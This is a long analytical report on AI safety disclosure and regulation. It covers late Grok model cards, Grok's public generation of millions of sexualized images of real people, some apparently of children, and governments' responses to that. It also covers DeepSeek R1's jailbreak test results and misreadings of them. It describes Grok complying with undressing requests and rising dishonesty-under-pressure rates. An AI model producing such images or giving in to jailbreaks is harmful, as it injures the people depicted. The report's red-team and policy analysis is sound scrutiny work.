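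xAI seems to have taken the criticism seriously, or at least to have decided that cards were worth publishing promptly. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) is dated 19 September, the day that model came out, and states that xAI evaluated it before release. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is also dated on release day, 17 November. It covers abuse, troubling tendencies in the model's behavior, and "dual-use" abilities, meaning knowledge that can serve both legitimate research and weapons.

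### Federal purchases

The US government did not wait for any of this before contracting with xAI. On 14 July 2025, six days after the MechaHitler posts, xAI announced a suite of products called xAI for Government. That summer the Defense Department gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and gave Anthropic, Google and OpenAI contracts with the same ceiling.

In September Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to question xAI's award, citing Grok's offensive output and Musk's earlier role in the government. Federal agencies kept buying from the company, which is now called SpaceXSI. Its list of announcements, on the page for *Grok Voice 3.0* (SpaceXSI, 2026), includes a 25 September agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government. On 22 December xAI announced that the Department of War, the administration's new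 name for the Defense Department, had selected it to supply frontier AI.

The July contract is weaker evidence of indifference to safety than its timing suggests. Officials must have begun work on it well before the MechaHitler posts, and giving four companies the same contract ceiling does not look like a judgment about any one of them. A military customer can also demand test results that the public never sees. Still, the department could have postponed the announcement until xAI had explained the posts.

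No Chinese lab could have won such a contract, however good its safety report. This difference in treatment is based on nationality, and it is justified because a military has good reason not to depend on a supplier that a rival government can compel. But published safety testing also had little visible influence on the purchase, since an American lab could sell to the Pentagon without a safety report.

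### Grok 4.5 and its first six days

A year later, the company again released a model before its model card, though the delay was shorter. By then SpaceX had bought xAI, which took the name SpaceXAI. On 8 July 2026, SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5, a model for programming and office work that it had trained with Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools. The next day, the newsletter *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) noted that there was no model card, although xAI had published cards for Grok 4 and 4.1. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July, six days after the launch.

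Axios' *Scoop* and CNA's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* both reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July, when developers could already use the model through SpaceXAI's console and Cursor. The company's own list of announcements now dates the model's introduction to 16 July, which would make the card two days early. SpaceXAI added the model to its consumer apps and X only on 22 July.

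So programmers and businesses, who are the most likely to connect a model to live systems, got the model before the model card was published, while the general public got it afterwards. Some of these early users need a card for compliance. The newsletter advised against using Grok 4.5 for "any regulated workload that needs a model card to clear review".

The card runs to 22 pages, about eight of which deal with safety. That makes it fuller than Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave about two pages to the subject. With its safeguards on, SpaceXAI reports, Grok 4.5 did the following:

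| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests under jailbreak attack | Complied with 0.73% |
| Harmful hacking requests | Complied with 7.8%, against 25.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 22.8% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 |
| Dangerous questions about biology | Refused 97.9% |
| Dangerous questions about chemistry | Refused 96.7% |
| Self-harm conversations | Failed to refuse or redirect the user in 0.5% |

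SpaceXAI built most of these tests itself, including the hacking test on which it far outperformed its rivals, so outsiders cannot easily check the comparison. In the chemistry test, about one dangerous question in thirty got past the full set of safeguards. With the safeguards off, the model scored 80.4% on a public test of reproducing known software vulnerabilities and building working attacks on them.

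SpaceXAI called the model's biology knowledge "sub-threshold" but did not give the threshold. Grok 4.5 got 65.5% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, but readers cannot tell whether that score is far below the threshold or just under it. Google's cards had at least defined critical levels and reported when a model crossed an alert threshold.

SpaceXAI also named no outside group that had tested the model's safety, and it did not mention its own risk framework. It did not disclose when it ran its tests, so readers cannot tell from the card whether the results informed the decision to launch. The card has no section on loss of control, one of the two main risks in the Grok 4 card. The closest tests measure political bias, honesty under pressure and flattery of the user.

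SpaceXAI also tested whether Grok 4.5 could help train and evaluate its own successors. It presented a high score as a selling point and didn't mention the risk. Google tests the same ability as a potential source of severe harm. Both views can be right, because the skill that speeds up a company's research could also let AI development move faster than people can supervise it.

The model card also shows signs of haste. Its first version gave Opus 4.8 a score of 0.0% on the vulnerability test and explained in a footnote that Anthropic's models had refused to take part. SpaceXAI's revised *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), dated 20 July, changes the score to 78.1%, taken from Anthropic's own tests without safeguards, which cuts Grok's lead from 80 points to about two. The revision also introduced a new mistake. It lists web-search scores of 40.7% for Opus and 38.4% for Grok, the same scores they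 got on an unrelated database test a page earlier. SpaceXAI had originally reported about 85% for both.

SpaceXAI put the model's rate of unsupported claims at 0.98%, counting false claims in answers to information-seeking questions. According to handyai, Artificial Analysis found a "hallucination rate" of 54%, up from 25% for the previous Grok. That figure concerns how often a model makes up an answer when it doesn't have the correct one. Someone choosing a model for legal or financial research would want both numbers, but the card includes only SpaceXAI's more favorable figure.

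### A quieter reception

The reaction in 2026 was much smaller. Besides handyai, the technology site Forkast complained that the launch came with no safety documentation (Park, 2026, *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*). Axios and CNA covered the price, the benchmark claims and the deal with Cursor without mentioning a card. No safety researcher at a rival lab seems to have objected publicly, as Barak and Marks did in 2025.

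The shorter gap explains part of this. Axios's 2025 launch story did not mention the missing card either, and Nolan's Fortune article appeared eight days after Grok 4 launched. Grok 4.5's card was already out eight days after its launch, so a reporter working at the same pace would have had no missing card to report. The new model also ranked fourth on Artificial Analysis's index, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and it launched without a scandal that week.

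But critics may also have stayed quiet because they had come to expect less of the company. That would be a poor reason, because California's SB 53 had since legally required developers to publish safety reports on time.

Nobody appears to have publicly accused SpaceXAI of breaking that law with Grok 4.5, and the dates alone would not prove that it did. SpaceXAI has not published the figures we would need to estimate whether the model exceeds the law's compute threshold, as we did for Kimi K2. The law also doesn't require the information to be in a document called a model card, so SpaceXAI could have met the deadline by publishing it on another page of its website.

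Critics could have put these questions to California's Attorney General. The Midas Project did complain about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex under the same law. If nobody examined Grok 4.5 in the same way, one American lab got closer scrutiny than another for reasons unrelated to nationality.

### Grok 4.6 and 4.7

The company's later releases are harder to judge, because the sources conflict or leave out the date that matters.

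| Model | Release | Date on card | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 (last update) | 8 to 42 days |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | 19 September 2025 | None |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | None |
| Grok 4.20 | By 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Unclear |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | None, but disputed |
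| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |

xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes the model as already available in the company's consumer apps, so xAI may have published the card after the release.

The dispute over Grok 4.6 arises from Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026), which reported that SpaceXAI had released a second consecutive model without a model card. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) bears the launch date. SpaceXAI could have added that date later, but the card also logs corrections made on 17 August, so a version existed before then. Forkast is not a strong source, because it credits its articles, including the one on Grok 4.5, to "minds", and it is unclear whether these are people. We think Forkast is more likely to have missed the card than SpaceXAI is to have backdated it. Any gap between the launch and the card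 lasted less than five days.

The Grok 4.6 card also includes some of the information missing from the previous one. SpaceXAI assessed biological and chemical risks against thresholds in its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, and gave outside evaluators a version of the model without safeguards to test its hacking ability. It did not name the evaluators and reported only that they had confirmed its own findings. SpaceXAI also disclosed results that had worsened. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 0.73% to 0.04% on its standard set of jailbreaks but rose from 1.5% to 3.9% on StrongREJECT, a published test. The rate at which the model lied under pressure nearly tripled, to 1.9%.

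Agencies could already read those results when AWS (2026) began offering Grok 4.6 on 28 August in the part of its cloud reserved for US government work. It is less clear whether buyers of Grok 4.7 could also read test results first. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the launch on 21 September, but a headline mentioning "safety upgrades" does not replace a dated card with test results.

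## Grok's sexualized images and the response of governments

Google, OpenAI and xAI received some bad press over late and missing safety reports but faced almost no official action. At the end of 2025, Grok caused harm by generating sexualized images that anyone on X could see, and governments reacted within days.

On 29 December X released a feature that let users alter photos of real people, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. A user could tag Grok's account and ask it to remove someone's clothes, put them in a bikini or change their pose. Grok complied without a jailbreak and posted the result publicly.

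xAI had reason to expect this. Branch (2026), in *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, recalls that Grok's image generator produced violent and nonconsensual sexual pictures in August 2024. By mid-2025, users were asking the chatbot to "remove her clothes". Staff could have tested for the problem by typing the same requests into the new feature before launch. But xAI may have had few people to do it. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a report that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025.

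### Counting the images

The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) estimated that Grok produced more than 4.4 million images in nine days. It conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 9 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualized, which implies about 3 million in all. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that an estimated 23,000 of those showed children, or one every 41 seconds.

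The totals differ mainly because CCDH also counted images of men and children. Almost two million of its three million images showed women, which is close to the Times' figure.

With a sample this large, sampling error could shift the three-million estimate by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 18,000 to 28,000, not counting mistakes in judging who looks like a child.

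CCDH also did not check whether the people shown had consented, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes. Branch therefore overstates the group's finding when he cites it for three million "nonconsensual" images. Vergnolle similarly presents the estimate for children as a minimum of 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, although CCDH counted sexualized images that probably showed children, some of which may not meet a legal definition of abuse material. Still, even a small fraction of these totals would be a serious failure for a product that its maker could switch off.

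### What X and xAI changed

On 9 January, X restricted the feature to paying users, who could still make the images. On 14 January, the company announced technical limits on editing pictures of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis". PC Gamer's *EU investigating Grok and X over whether it made citizens 'collateral damage'* reports that these limits applied to subscribers too. X also blocked the feature in places where such images are illegal. Engadget reported that the separate Grok app would still undress people after 14 January.

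In public, the company mostly blamed its users and critics. X's safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences (Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). Musk complained that Grok's critics wanted an "excuse for censorship" (Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship*). In July xAI sued a user it accused of bypassing Grok's safeguards to make illegal images (Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice*, 2026).

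Users who asked for these images bear responsibility, but so does the company. Unlike photo-editing software on someone's laptop, Grok made each picture and published it from its own account. The claim that users evaded safeguards also poorly describes what happened in January, when an ordinary request was often enough.

### Blocks and investigations

| Government | First formal step | Grounds | Latest known position |
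|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocks on Grok by 12 January 2026 | Sexual deepfakes | Blocks were temporary |
| France | Deepfakes added to a criminal inquiry on 2 January | Criminal law | Prosecutor still seeking Musk's formal investigation in late August |
| United Kingdom | Investigation of X on 12 January | Online Safety Act | Open on 14 October, no findings |
| European Union | Proceedings against X on 26 January | Digital Services Act | Undecided on 3 December |
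| US federal agencies | None by 18 February | None | Continued use of Grok |

Indonesia and Malaysia acted most forcefully, by blocking Grok. A block protects people quickly because officials don't have to prove a breach first, but it also cuts off every harmless use. Branch points out that neither country is a model of liberal democracy. Their willingness to block Grok is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous they thought it was.

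Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and demanded an answer within four days, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. It opened its investigation a week after first contacting X. The Online Safety Act requires X to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures against intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material, and remove such material quickly. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to have the site blocked.

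These powers apply to X but not to xAI, which built the model. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) reports that the act limits Ofcom's power to act on illegal images made by standalone chatbots. Ofcom can examine whether X did enough to stop the images spreading, but it has little power over xAI's decision to release a model that would make them.

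In February Ofcom announced that researchers would test X and Grok from accounts it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the case. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that, as of 14 October, the regulator had found that accounts without an age check could still open pornography on X in certain circumstances. X fixed this, and Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children from pornography, without ruling on it, to concentrate on illegal material. Nine months into the investigation, Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional notice of contravention, which must come before any fine.

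The European Commission first responded in early January, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said, "This is not spicy. This is illegal," according to UNN's *European Commission and UK demand explanations from X over AI-generated sexualized images*. The Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. It announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that it would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its service.

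The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published mentioned Grok. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between Grok and X and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so the reports should have included it. X could argue that the chatbot is a separate product, but Vergnolle's reading seems right, at least for the version of Grok that replies to users on X.

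The two agreements that European regulators reached with X in 2026 do not settle the image case. In May, Ofcom accepted X's commitments on terrorist and hate content. In July, the Commission accepted X's remedies for the faults that had led to a €120 million fine in December 2025, as Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports. The fine concerned deceptive design, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data, and the Commission imposed it more than three weeks before the image feature appeared.

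### The French criminal case

The French inquiry began in January 2025, a year before the scandal, after a lawmaker alleged that biased algorithms distorted what people saw on X. Paris prosecutors widened it when Grok wrote posts that allegedly denied the Holocaust, which is a crime in France. Two members of parliament, Arthur Delaporte and Éric Bothorel, alerted prosecutors to the deepfakes on 2 January 2026. The prosecutors added the deepfakes to the existing case and noted that the offense carries up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine (itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*).

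On 3 February police searched X's Paris office together with Europol, the EU's police agency. In March the prosecutors told the US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission that someone might have orchestrated the deepfake controversy to raise the value of X and xAI, according to NDTV's *French Prosecutors Seek Charges Against Elon Musk's X Over Child Abuse Content*. They have not proved this, and the view that X and xAI were careless does not depend on it.

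Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, did not attend interviews in April. Investigating judges took over in May, and Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that the prosecutor asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. This status means a judge sees serious grounds for suspicion, but it does not establish guilt or guarantee a trial. Yaccarino had left X in July 2025, so any case against her presumably concerns earlier events. In late August, Johanna Brousse, who leads the prosecutor's cybercrime section, used a book to call again for Musk's formal investigation (Noude, 2026, *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*).

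### Federal agencies as customers

Branch argues that US federal agencies did not intervene while US allies used their enforcement powers. He works for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that campaigns for tighter control of technology companies, but much of his evidence comes from the government's own statements and records.

In its guidance, the White House budget office tells agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, monitor it, and stop using it when they cannot reduce the risks. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that misuse of AI "requires accountability". Yet the Department of Energy was trying out Grok at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons, while the department's own inventory listed the testing and impact assessment as in progress. Shortly after the scandal, Defense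 Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would run on the Pentagon's classified and unclassified networks.

The administration could answer that a tool for summarizing documents in a laboratory differs from an image editor on a social network, and that agencies can add their own safeguards. That is fair as far as this particular fault goes, but the scandal also showed how xAI decided what was ready for release, which any buyer should want to know. Branch reports that neither Kratsios nor the administration had clearly explained why Grok met the government's standard of being "truth-seeking and accurate".

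Some of Branch's comparisons are too favorable to the allies. He presents the French search as a check on compliance with European digital safety law, but prosecutors were investigating suspected crimes in an existing inquiry. He also says that formal EU and British investigations, among other pressures, led X to adopt fuller restrictions, but X announced those restrictions on 14 January, twelve days before the Commission opened its proceedings.

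His main contrast still holds, though action by an American state partly weakens it. In January, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into xAI and demanded that the company stop producing the images. US rules also now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, according to *Targeted and Ignored*, a study of deepfakes of members of the European Parliament (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026). The EU has no fixed deadline. But a removal deadline does little against a chatbot that was producing about 190 sexualized images a minute.

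These governments were all responding to the same lab and the same images, so the differences between their responses must come from the governments. Britain and the EU had online safety regulators that were required to investigate. The United States had no close equivalent, which may explain why no federal agency opened a similar case. It does not explain the purchases, because an agency can suspend its use of a product without a new law. The US federal government had the closest commercial and political ties to Musk's companies, and it appears to have asked the least of them.

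### The American objection to European enforcement

US officials object that the European cases restrict free speech and treat American companies unfairly. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the €120 million fine in December 2025 an attack on American technology platforms. Vergnolle writes of "intense pressure from the US administration" to scale back DSA enforcement. The French case has added to the strain, according to Report's *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

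The free-speech objection has some force against parts of the French case. American law generally protects Holocaust denial, and a criminal inquiry into how a platform ranks posts could worry even people with no sympathy for Musk. The objection has very little force when applied to sexualized images of children. Branch mentions a man in Charlotte, North Carolina, who was sentenced in January 2026 to 78 months for child sexual abuse material, some of it AI-generated.

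The record of fines also makes it hard to argue that Brussels punishes only American companies. By December 2026 the Commission had fined three firms under the DSA, as inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* reports:

| Company | Home country | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| AliExpress | China | €550 million |
| Temu | China | €200 million |
| X | United States | €120 million |

The Chinese retailers paid more, but this does not show a bias against China either. The companies broke different rules and differ in size, and three fines are too few to reveal a pattern.

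The complaint that Europe has been slow is better founded. The Commission says its decisions must survive in court and that it prefers improvements to fines. But Vergnolle argues that if regulators cannot enforce the law against such plainly illegal content, they will struggle with contested harms such as disinformation. American pressure may have contributed to the delay, but the length of the case is not good evidence of that, because the Commission's proceedings against TikTok have also run for years.

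### Illegal images and missing reports

Regulators questioned X within about a week of the feature's launch, while Google faced no official inquiry over its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The harm from Grok was far more visible and had identifiable victims. It also fell under existing laws with a defined offense and a designated enforcer. The Seoul commitments have no enforcer, and California's SB 53 does not cover this kind of harm.

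Enforcement has nevertheless produced less than the early announcements suggested. The latest updates on the British, French and EU cases report no fine or settlement over the images. Grok was changed within sixteen days, under pressure from public outrage, regulators' letters and blocks in two countries, before any investigation had got far. Fear of regulatory action seems to have mattered more than regulators' decisions since then.

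The DSA required X to describe its risks, but X left Grok out of its risk reports. Making safety documents compulsory has limited effect unless someone reads them and objects to what is missing, preferably before the harm occurs.

In response to the scandal, the EU has aimed its rules more directly at AI developers. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has banned systems that generate sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said that removing content after the harm is "not nearly enough" (Axadle, *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*). Vergnolle doubts that the EU needed a new rule when it had not fully enforced the old one, but Ofcom's inability to pursue xAI shows that a rule for platforms alone is not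 enough.

That gap also affects comparisons with Chinese labs. Regulators could easily target X because one group of companies built the model, ran the social network and published the pictures. A lab that only releases open weights, in any country, has no such network to regulate, even if strangers use its model to make the same kind of images. Shultz and colleagues found that most sexual deepfakes sit on small sites, often offshore, that escape the DSA's strictest duties. They want the new ban to also cover the misuse of open-weight models. Unless it does, regulators may treat a hosted American chatbot more harshly than a downloadable Chinese model that does the same damage, simply because the chatbot's owner is easier to reach.

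## DeepSeek R1: criticism, tests and bans

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. People could download the weights and run the model on their own computers, or use DeepSeek's app, which sent their conversations to the company's servers. The app soon topped Apple's US download chart. DeepSeek described R1's training in a technical paper but published very little about its safety.

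Critics said that R1 rarely refused harmful requests, that the app sent personal data to China, that the model censored political topics, and that DeepSeek had released it without a safety report. They often made several of these complaints at once, though some concern the app and others the model. A company that runs the weights on its own servers sends DeepSeek no data, but it also goes without any filters that DeepSeek adds to the app.

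The test results date from 2025, and the labs have since replaced the tested models (DeepSeek has reached V4). The results help explain the reaction to R1, but they don't show which lab is safer today.

### Data in China and the bans on the app

DeepSeek's own privacy policy firmly supported the complaint about data. Julia Stoyanovich, who directs the Center for Responsible AI at New York University, told a House Science subcommittee that DeepSeek stored chat histories, device information and IP addresses in China, and had not made clear whether it reused conversations for training (*Testimony of Dr. Julia Stoyanovich*, 2025). *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with the intelligence services. It also says the login page contained code linked to China Mobile, which the United States has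 banned over its military ties.

Governments acted on this complaint within weeks.

| Government | Action in early 2025 | Whom it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Data protection authority blocked the app | The public |
| South Korea | New downloads suspended at the privacy regulator's request, from February to April | The public |
| Taiwan and Australia | Bans on government devices | Officials |
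| United States | Navy and NASA told staff not to use it; Texas banned it from state devices | Officials |

CSIS describes all four foreign actions as bans on government devices, but Italy and South Korea restricted the app for everyone. Italy acted "to protect users' data", according to a headline in SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*. The same Italian authority had temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, also over privacy, so its action against DeepSeek is poor evidence that Chinese companies are treated differently.

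The device bans do depend on nationality, which is relevant here because an official who pastes a draft policy into a chatbot should care which government can demand a copy. That concern would apply however safe R1 was. It doesn't justify banning the weights, which an agency can run on its own machines.

People nevertheless used the bans as evidence about the model. In March, a Fortune article (2025) on a security audit of Anthropic's Claude mentioned the actions by the US Navy and Australia and called R1's risks "glaringly obvious". But a ban over data storage is not evidence of how a model responds to a jailbreak. The article also reported that Anthropic had quietly removed several safety commitments from its website. Anthropic replied that it still stood by them.

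A bipartisan House committee on China called DeepSeek a "profound threat" in April 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *China’s DeepSeek labeled national security threat in bipartisan House committee report* (2025). The committee accused the company of sending American users' data to China and of training its models on data unlawfully taken from American AI companies, but neither accusation is about whether R1 was safe to release.

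Censorship drew plenty of criticism but was not the basis for any of the bans in the table. Dyos (2025) reported in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* that R1 changed the subject when users asked about the 1989 killings at Tiananmen Square. Chinese rules require chatbots to reflect "core socialist values". Clark (2025) said in *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to the House committee on China, that Anthropic's tests had found a consistent bias in favor of the Chinese Communist Party.

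The flyingpenguin blog post *DeepSeek Jailbreaks and Power as Geopolitical Gaming* argues that it is inconsistent to fault Chinese models both for suppressing speech and for being too permissive. But both criticisms can be true, because a model can avoid discussing Tiananmen and still explain how to write malware. The post is more convincing when it objects to critics treating open weights as a peculiarly Chinese hazard, since many Western organizations release them too.

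### Cisco's fifty prompts

The most quoted evidence on refusals came from Cisco, the American networking company, which tested R1 with researchers from the University of Pennsylvania and published the results on 31 January. The team drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests in seven categories, such as cybercrime and misinformation. A program tried to jailbreak R1 on each prompt, and people helped verify its successes. The attack success rate is the share of prompts on which the program succeeded. The tests cost less than $50.

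R1 failed on every prompt. Cisco charted the other models' figures, and ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm, but security experts claim* lists them.

| Model | Developer | Attack success rate | Prompts resisted, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 100% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 96% | 2 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 86% | 7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 64% | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 36% (26% in ITPro) | 32 |
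| o1-preview | OpenAI | 26% | 37 |

Sources disagree on the figure for Claude. ITPro gives 26%, but SecurityWeek reports that every model other than R1 and o1 scored between 36% and 96%, which would put Claude at 36%. ITPro's own breakdown supports the higher number. In it, Claude failed 87.5% of the cybercrime prompts, which fits 7 out of 8, and about 26% of the rest, or 11 out of 42. That makes 18 failures in 50, or 36%.

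Cisco wrote that R1's result "contrasts starkly with other leading models". That is fair for o1-preview and Claude, but Llama resisted only two more prompts than R1 out of fifty, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Llama is also the closest American match for R1 in the test, because Meta lets anyone download its weights. If companies should be warned off R1 because it failed nearly every prompt, they should be warned off Llama too.

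Many readers never learned this. Dyos compared R1 only with o1-preview, the model that did best. But Futurism reported that Llama had "flunked almost as badly", and a commenter on Cisco's post pointed out that neither Llama nor GPT-4o did much better.

R1's novelty explains some of the extra attention. It had just astonished the industry, while Llama 3.1 was an older and weaker model. Novelty had a similar effect in an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), NewsGuard found that R1 failed to debunk false claims 83% of the time and ranked tenth out of eleven chatbots. The other ten were Western, so at least one of them ranked below R1, but NewsGuard did not say which because it names a chatbot's score only when it first adds the chatbot to its comparison. That rule treats every company alike, but here it disclosed DeepSeek's bad score while withholding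 a Western company's worse one.

Cisco also had a commercial interest, since its post recommends that businesses buy third-party guardrails, which Cisco sells. This is no reason to doubt the count, because HarmBench is public and others could repeat the test. A more serious limitation is that, according to Wired, the researchers ran the model locally, so they did not test the extra filters on DeepSeek's own website and app.

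Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms", though ITPro noted that there was no direct evidence for this. A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek put less effort into safety, but *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) offers some support for Cisco's suspicion. It found signs that R1 was much less safe than V3, the DeepSeek model it was based on, and asked whether training a model to reason can weaken its safeguards.

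### How CSIS reversed the figures

The CSIS article makes the gap between R1 and its American rivals look far larger than it was. It correctly reports that R1 blocked none of the prompts in Cisco's test, but then says that GPT-4o "blocked 86 percent of harmful prompts" and that Gemini blocked 64 percent. Those figures are Cisco's attack success rates, the shares of prompts that the two models failed to block.

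| Model | Share blocked, according to CSIS | Share blocked in Cisco's test |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 14% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64% | 36% |

CSIS read R1's 100% as the share of attacks that succeeded, but read GPT-4o's and Gemini's numbers, from the same scale, as the share blocked. This widened GPT-4o's lead over R1 from 14 percentage points to 86. It also put GPT-4o ahead of Gemini, although Gemini resisted the attacks better. Other outlets read the numbers correctly. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* garbled GPT-4o's name but called its 86% an attack success rate and described it as "concerning".

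Another figure in the article seems to have changed meaning. CSIS says DeepSeek is 11 times more likely to be "exploited by cybercriminals" than other AI models. The figure probably comes from a study described by the Cloud Security Alliance, which found R1 11 times more likely than o1 to produce harmful output. It compares R1 only with o1, one of the most resistant models available, and does not measure how often criminals used either model.

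These errors matter because the authors used the figures to urge the Trump administration to ban DeepSeek under the law that Congress had passed against TikTok. They also thought R1's missing guardrails could give allied governments, wary of angering Beijing over data, "an opening" to prohibit any AI model that fails to take safety into account. On the correct figures, a government that applied this rule evenly would also have had to scrutinize Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o.

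We see no reason to suspect deliberate distortion. The metric is easy to misread, and people are less likely to check a number when it supports what they already believe. But a policymaker who relied on the article would have thought that American labs had largely solved the problem, when most had not.

R1 was still less safe than most of its rivals, as other researchers confirmed. In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 gave ten times as many unsafe answers as OpenAI's o3-mini, and its unsafe answers were more detailed. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's models handled plainly harmful requests well but were vulnerable to jailbreaks, and that their safety differed considerably between Chinese and English. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) cites Cisco's findings and then tests the models against categories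 from the Chinese government's own safety rules, so the concern did not depend on American standards.

The ranking also depends on what a tester measures. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) found that people who can retrain a model can easily remove its safeguards, and that this was as true of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku as of R1. Cisco's own researchers later became more cautious. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) warn that success rates from one-message attacks may not be enough to base security decisions on, because the models rank differently in longer conversations.

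### Amodei and the bioweapons questions

The most serious claim about R1's refusals came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in a *ChinaTalk* interview released on 5 February (Schneider, 2025). Anthropic tests whether models will give information about biological weapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. Amodei said DeepSeek's model "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" and had no blocks at all against producing such information.

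He then said he did not think current models were "literally dangerous in this way", though they might be later that year or the next. Quoting only the first remark turns a warning about the future into a claim that R1 could already help someone build a weapon.

Amodei didn't say which DeepSeek model Anthropic had tested, how many questions it had asked or how other models had scored. Clark gave some figures in his answers to Congress seven months later, but they concern R1-0528, an update that DeepSeek released in May. Anthropic gave this model 24 expert-level biological weapons questions that specialists had rated as concerning. R1-0528 refused 4 of them, and two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12.

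A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few questions. But Anthropic's own models refused only about half the time. Representative Haley Stevens, whose question Clark was answering, had assumed that Claude consistently refused such requests. Clark also wrote that the R1 models' abilities did not create "materially new national security risks", which is consistent with what Amodei had said in February.

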